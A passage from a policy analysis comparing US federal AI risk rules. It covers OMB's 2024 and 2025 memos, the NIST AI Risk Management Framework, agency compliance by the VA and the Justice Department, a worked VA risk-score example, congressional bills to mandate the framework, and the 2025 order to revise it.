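OMB's paragraph on testing omits OSTP's minimum standard of existing human performance. OMB also did little with the Blueprint's principle on data privacy. Friedler and Selbst suggest, partly from anecdote, that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already covered this, and that a different part of OMB handled privacy.

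NIST's AI RMF does not prescribe a risk tolerance. As Friedler and Selbst read it, an organisation with a high tolerance could implement the framework successfully while doing little or nothing about its risks. They contrast this with OMB's approach, which followed OSTP in naming the effects on people that agencies must address.

This contrast seems right but incomplete, because OMB left agencies some discretion. It required them to stop using AI if its risks "exceed an acceptable level" and they could not reduce them enough, but it did not define that level. OMB was also arguably closer to NIST on independent evaluation, since it accepted a reviewer from within the agency and did not ask for the outside access that OSTP had wanted. Friedler and Selbst print the Blueprint and the memo side by side, but not the AI RMF, so their comparison is strong evidence that OMB borrowed from the Blueprint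 and much weaker evidence that it took little from NIST.

### How agencies complied

Friedler and Selbst also looked at the inventories that agencies published after the 2024 election. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 229 uses of AI. Of these, 145 affected rights or safety, and almost all of those 145 had extensions. The VA thoroughly evaluated the systems without extensions. It admitted that the performance of a model that predicts suicide risk was declining over time and said an update was under way.

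The Justice Department reported 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. But it entered "None" under key risks for every system in operation that it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, which is supposed to detect gunshots and is known for false alarms. The VA mostly missed the deadline that Justice met on paper, but its entries are far more informative about risk. OMB could require agencies to fill in the form, but it relied on them to do so honestly and on its own staff to notice when they didn't.

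### The 2025 replacement

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. The memo stayed in place until 3 April, when OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21.

OMB's M-25-21 mentions neither the Blueprint nor the AI RMF. It refers instead to Executive Order 13960 of December 2020, in which Trump set out principles for trustworthy AI in government. In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

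Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* described M-25-21 and a companion memo on procurement, M-25-22, as "large-scale changes". That fits their tone and priorities, but the rules on risk changed less. OMB kept the definition of AI, the chief AI officers, the public inventories and the duty to stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices. It merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies 365 days to comply. M-25-22 required contracts for high-impact uses to ensure compliance with the minimum practices. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, also saw similarities to the Biden guidance, within a more flexible model that agencies drive.

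Most of the protections OMB removed were for individuals. Friedler and Selbst point out that OMB dropped the requirement to notify people of adverse decisions and the general right to opt out. Participants in a pilot programme should still be able to opt out "when possible", but OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices. OMB also removed elections and many educational uses from the list of AI it presumes to be high-impact.

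Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" had also disappeared. M-24-10 required agencies to reduce disparities that led to harmful bias, whether or not the law already prohibited them. M-25-21 has agencies monitor for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil rights law, and make "appropriate mitigations". Trump narrowed this further in another order by rejecting disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory if it looks neutral but harms one group more than another, as many biased algorithms do.

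Other cuts are harder to interpret. M-25-21 has about 9,700 words, compared with 14,700 in its predecessor, and OMB may have cut some of the text simply because it seemed redundant. Friedler and Selbst say that in several places they can't tell whether OMB meant to change the policy.

One addition is a signature from the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact system. This moved OMB somewhat closer to NIST, which also lets organisations accept a risk. But OMB also stopped mentioning NIST's framework, and the resemblance doesn't show that OMB was drawing on it.

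### One risk score under three sets of rules

The VA's Care Assessment Needs score sorts patients by risk, using a set of logistic regression models. Logistic regression is a simple and old statistical method. It gives each fact about a patient a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose a simplified model with invented weights estimates a veteran's chance of being admitted to hospital in the coming year. Its score, *z*, starts at −3 and rises by 0.7 for each admission in the past year and by 1 for heart failure. A veteran with two admissions and heart failure has *z* = −3 + 1.4 + 1 = −0.6, which gives a probability of about 35%. A veteran with neither has *z* = −3 and a probability of about 5%. Nurses then offer extra care to the patients with the highest scores.

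Even a three-term formula counts as AI under both OMB memos if the VA learned its weights from past cases. OMB wrote in both that no system is "too simple" to qualify. If a doctor had chosen the weights by hand, the formula would be a set of human-defined rules, which neither memo counts as AI.

To count as affecting rights under M-24-10, the score must also be a principal basis for the nurses' decisions about who gets the extra care. OMB's 2025 list names patient risk assessment, so the VA would have to presume that such a use is high-impact unless an official documented why it was not.

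Now suppose that tests show the score misses 20 of every 100 men who later need hospital care, and 35 of every 100 women.

| | AI RMF alone | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the VA act? | No | Yes, by 1 December 2024, or stop using the score | Yes, by 3 April 2026, or stop using the score |
| The gap between men and women | Measure it, then apply the VA's own risk tolerance | Reduce it if it leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or decreases equity | Monitor for adverse effects and make "appropriate mitigations" |
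| Notice to a woman who is refused extra care because of her score | Left to the VA | Required | Not required |
| Opting out of the score | Left to the VA | Where practicable | Only in a pilot, when possible |
| Human review of the decision | Suggested | Where practicable | When appropriate |

Under the AI RMF alone, the VA could record the gap and accept it. M-24-10 would have required the VA to look for the gap, and the VA would have had trouble justifying it. Under M-25-21, the VA would still have to test the score and have someone sign for the risk, but that person could more easily argue that a gap of this size was lawful and needed no correction. Extensions and waivers could loosen the requirements of either memo.

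The loss of notice also weakens the right to human review that OMB kept. A woman whom the score wrongly ranks as low-risk may never get a call from the nurse and may not know that a model was involved. She might learn that the score exists if she thought to look in the VA's public inventory, but she would not learn there how it had ranked her.

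## Attempts to make the NIST framework mandatory, and its revision

OMB never required agencies to use the AI RMF itself. Some members of Congress introduced bills in 2023, 2024 and 2026 that would require agencies to use it, but none has become law. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to rewrite parts of the framework, which changes what such a law would require.

### The Moran–Warner bill and its House companion

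Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced S. 3205 on 2 November 2023, the day after OMB published its draft memo. Under the bill, U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (2023), three bodies would have acted in turn:

- NIST would have had one year from enactment to write guidelines for agencies. These had to include minimum requirements for profiles, and standards that a supplier must attest to meeting before an agency could buy its AI.
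- OMB would then have had 180 days to require agencies to build the framework and NIST's guidelines into their risk management.
- The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which writes the government's purchasing rules, would have had another year to add "risk-based compliance with the framework" to them.

Agency heads would have had to align all their AI policies and practices with the framework. Government contracts would have required suppliers to act consistently with it and to give "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing. OSTP, by contrast, had in mind access for outside researchers and journalists.

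FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill would require federal agencies to use AI risk framework* said OMB would have "just 180 days" to issue its guidance. That makes the bill sound much faster than it was, because the 180 days began only when NIST had finished. If the bill had become law on the day Moran introduced it, and NIST had used its full year, OMB's guidance would have been due on 1 May 2025, five months after M-24-10's minimum practices took effect and four weeks after the Trump administration replaced M-24-10. The officials who had just removed the framework from OMB's memo would probably have had to make it mandatory.

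Some of the other deadlines do not fit together well. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, had one year from enactment to study how applying the framework had affected agencies. OMB also had one year to send Congress its first report on whether agencies conformed to the framework. By then, NIST's guidelines might have only just come out, and OMB's guidance would not yet have been due.

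The bill exempts national security systems, but only from the subsection on agencies' use of AI. The purchasing rules are in a separate subsection, so on a literal reading they would have applied to national security systems too. The sponsors may not have intended this.

Representatives Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn, Don Beyer and Marcus Molinaro, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the House companion, H.R. 6936, on 10 January 2024. In *Bills in US Congress Would Require Federal Agencies and Vendors to Implement* (2024), the law firm Mayer Brown attributes the same requirements to both bills and warns that suppliers who fail to comply could become ineligible for AI contracts. It also quotes the bills' definition of AI, which comes from the 2020 Act and differs from both NIST's and OMB's, so agencies would have had to work with three definitions.

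The bills had broad support. Axios' *Senate NIST AI bill gets House companion* (2024) reported that industry groups and academics were pushing for the measure because they wanted the government to set an example and make practice more uniform. R Street's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024* (2024) said it could improve the safety and security of federal AI. R Street's Adam Thierer had objected to White House pressure over the Blueprint, but the two positions are consistent because the bill would have bound only agencies and the companies that chose to sell to them.

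Neither bill became law. The American Institute of Physics's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* lists only one action on S. 3205, its introduction. The entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*, calls the bill "now defunct". H.R. 6936 went to two House committees and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

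### Why the sponsors wanted a statute

Lieu's office explained in *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024) that the bill was needed because federal agencies "are not currently required to use this framework". This was still true after OMB issued its final memo two months later.

In the same announcement, Michael Clauser of the software company Okta said the bill would complement Biden's executive order by supplying "the legislative authority" to bind agencies and their vendors. OMB had told commenters that it already had legal authority to bind agencies, so Clauser's point is stronger for vendors and for the long term. A president can revoke an order and OMB can rewrite a memo, and both happened within 15 months. A statute would have prevented OMB from dropping the framework unless Congress changed the law.

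The sponsors made these arguments before OMB issued either final memo. There is less evidence of what they thought afterwards. When FedScoop covered their new bill in 2026, it quoted Beyer calling the measure "a natural starting point" that "lays the foundation for harnessing the power of AI", both phrases from the January 2024 announcement. Lieu, Nunn and Beyer's decision to try again shows that they thought OMB's memos were not enough, but the recycled statement does not explain why.

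Several of the supporters quoted in 2024 had a commercial interest. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, called itself an "early adopter" of the framework, so a mandate would presumably have cost it less than competitors that still had to adopt it. Microsoft and Okta also sell to the government. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had no obvious commercial interest. He argued mainly that agencies often lack the expertise to evaluate the AI they buy, and that the bill would help to supply it.

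### The defence bill amendments and H.R. 8819

Lieu next tried the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, to which members often attach measures that have little to do with defence. The 2020 law that ordered the AI RMF had passed as part of an earlier one. Lieu (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, proposed adding a section on federal AI standards to the fiscal 2026 bill.

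Under the amendment, NIST would write "standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements", for AI that agencies or their contractors operate, for managing its risks, and for labelling synthetic content. These would have to be consistent with the framework. Unlike S. 3205, the amendment gives OMB no part in requiring the framework and drops the suppliers' attestation. When NIST judged a standard ready, it would send it to the Secretary of Commerce, who has the power to make such standards binding on agencies. The amendment sets no deadline for the main standards and exempts national security systems, though NIST would review policies written for those systems to see whether other agencies could use them.

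The amendment evidently did not become law, because Lieu proposed a bill the following spring and another amendment in June 2026, this time to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, H.R. 8800. That amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments No. 1 to No. 320, with only No. 43 missing, and none of those listed is Lieu's. The House passed the bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Negotiators could in principle still add similar language when they reconcile the bill with the Senate's.

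The standalone bill, H.R. 8819, dates from 14 May 2026. Its official record, U.S. Congress' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), gives its purpose in the same words as S. 3205. According to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*, agencies would have to use the framework and work with NIST on further standards consistent with it. NIST would recommend training. The standards would also apply when agencies bought AI, which would affect vendors. National security systems would again be exempt. FedScoop mentions no deadlines and no role for OMB.

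H.R. 8819 went to the House Science Committee, and there is no sign of further action since. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A "theoretical baseline"

FedScoop's article on H.R. 8819 also quotes the House's bipartisan task force on AI, which reported in 2024 that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". That judgement seems to count against the bill. The task force recommended that Congress support NIST in producing more voluntary guidance for agencies, such as a profile for specific federal systems.

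Two of the three sponsors of H.R. 8819 belonged to the task force that had made this criticism, Lieu as co-leader and Beyer as a member. Lieu has also continued to work on voluntary measures. In April 2026, he and the task force's Republican leader, Jay Obernolte, introduced a package of more than 20 proposals. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026) says the package would advance voluntary standards and "promote" consistent use of risk-management frameworks.

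The task force was right about the framework, because a standard normally lets an outsider check whether a product or organisation meets it, and the AI RMF has no such test. If a law required only that the VA use the framework, the VA could comply and still accept the gap between men and women in its patient risk score.

NIST says its framework is not a checklist, but some supporters of the 2024 bill seem to have missed this. Russell Harrison of IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, welcomed mandatory standards as "a useful checklist".

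But both S. 3205 and the 2025 amendment went beyond requiring the framework. S. 3205 would have required NIST to write standards for suppliers and minimum requirements for profiles. The amendment went further and called for standards that "enable conformity assessment", meaning that systems could be tested against them. That answers much of the task force's objection, but it also means that the law's effect would have depended on standards NIST had not yet written. The VA would have had to reduce the gap in error rates if NIST had set a maximum difference, but very little would have changed if NIST had asked only for documentation.

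### The order to revise the framework

NIST now seems to have less freedom to write those standards. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, includes an instruction to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". NIST repeats this instruction at the top of the framework's web pages.

The executive summary of version 1.0 uses none of these three terms, but it does have related language. It lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, and it warns that AI can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes". It also names sustainability as a core concept of responsible AI and says responsible AI should produce technology that is "equitable and accountable".

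The closest match is in the framework's Core, where the third category under Govern gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes". A subcategory under Measure also covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. False information is covered mainly in the generative AI profile. The instruction mentions the framework but not the profile, so NIST could follow its exact wording without changing the profile.

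On a narrow reading, NIST might only rewrite one category, cut a subcategory and change a few sentences. The employer with the hiring tool would still have to look for harmful bias under Measure. On a broader reading, NIST could remove most of the framework's material on unequal outcomes, though the 2020 Act limits this somewhat because it directs NIST to define fairness and bias as aspects of trustworthiness.

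Michael Kratsios, who heads OSTP under Trump, defended the instruction before a House Science subcommittee in January 2026. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reports that he said NIST should concentrate on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement, and that "political rhetoric" devalues and corrupts its work. This is a reasonable concern about a phrase like "social responsibility", which nobody can measure precisely. It fits other passages less well, because the difference between a tool's error rates for men and women can be measured, as can the electricity used to train a model. Much of the Govern function is about management rather than metrology, yet the Action Plan does not ask NIST to remove it.

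At the same hearing, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Action Plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI". Haley Stevens, another Democrat, objected to the administration's proposed budget cuts at NIST. Roll Call does not quote either of them on the deleted references.

Most of the criticism in FedScoop's *Vetting of 'ideological bias' in AI models in new Trump plan* was about a purchasing rule, not the revision of the AI RMF. The plan and an executive order on the same day called for the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center called this "an impossible standard", and Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute called it the order's "biggest error". Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics said that federal purchasing can put "significant downstream pressure"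 on product design, especially at smaller firms that rely on government buyers. A mandatory framework would put the same sort of pressure on vendors.

FedScoop wrote that after the revision, companies, especially federal contractors, "would not be required to manage the risks associated with those issues". The AI RMF had never required them to, although a contract or a law like S. 3205 could have.

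More than 16 months after the Action Plan, NIST does not appear to have published a new version. Its website still described the revision as in progress in August 2026. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a personal project that matches security controls to the framework, still used version 1.0 on 10 November. This is weak evidence by itself, but someone maintaining such a project would have good reason to notice a new version.

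Meanwhile, NIST has kept building on the framework. In April 2026 it announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Neither the profile nor the revision seems to be finished, and NIST may have to adjust the profile if the revision changes the Core.

### Which version a law would mandate

S. 3205 and the 2025 amendment both define the framework as NIST's 2023 document "or any successor document", so agencies would have had to follow the revised framework once NIST issued it, without another vote in Congress. H.R. 8819 has the same lead sponsor as the amendment and may well use the same definition. FedScoop's article on H.R. 8819 does not mention the revision, although FedScoop had reported the instruction to NIST ten months earlier. The article's readers would reasonably have assumed that agencies would use the existing framework.

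If a new version of the framework dropped every passage on inequitable outcomes, the VA could still compare its score's errors for men and women. But officials who wanted to make that comparison could no longer cite the framework as the reason, and an agency that preferred not to make it would find it easier to stop.

Congress could avoid this by naming version 1.0 in the law, but that version is almost four years old, and agencies would be tied to it until Congress acted again. Congress could also write the important subjects into the statute and let NIST update the methods. S. 3205 did a little of this by requiring NIST to show agencies how to reduce "risks to people and the planet". Revising the framework would not have removed that duty. Lieu's amendment, drafted a month after the Action Plan, calls for NIST to help agencies reduce risks but does not mention people or the planet.
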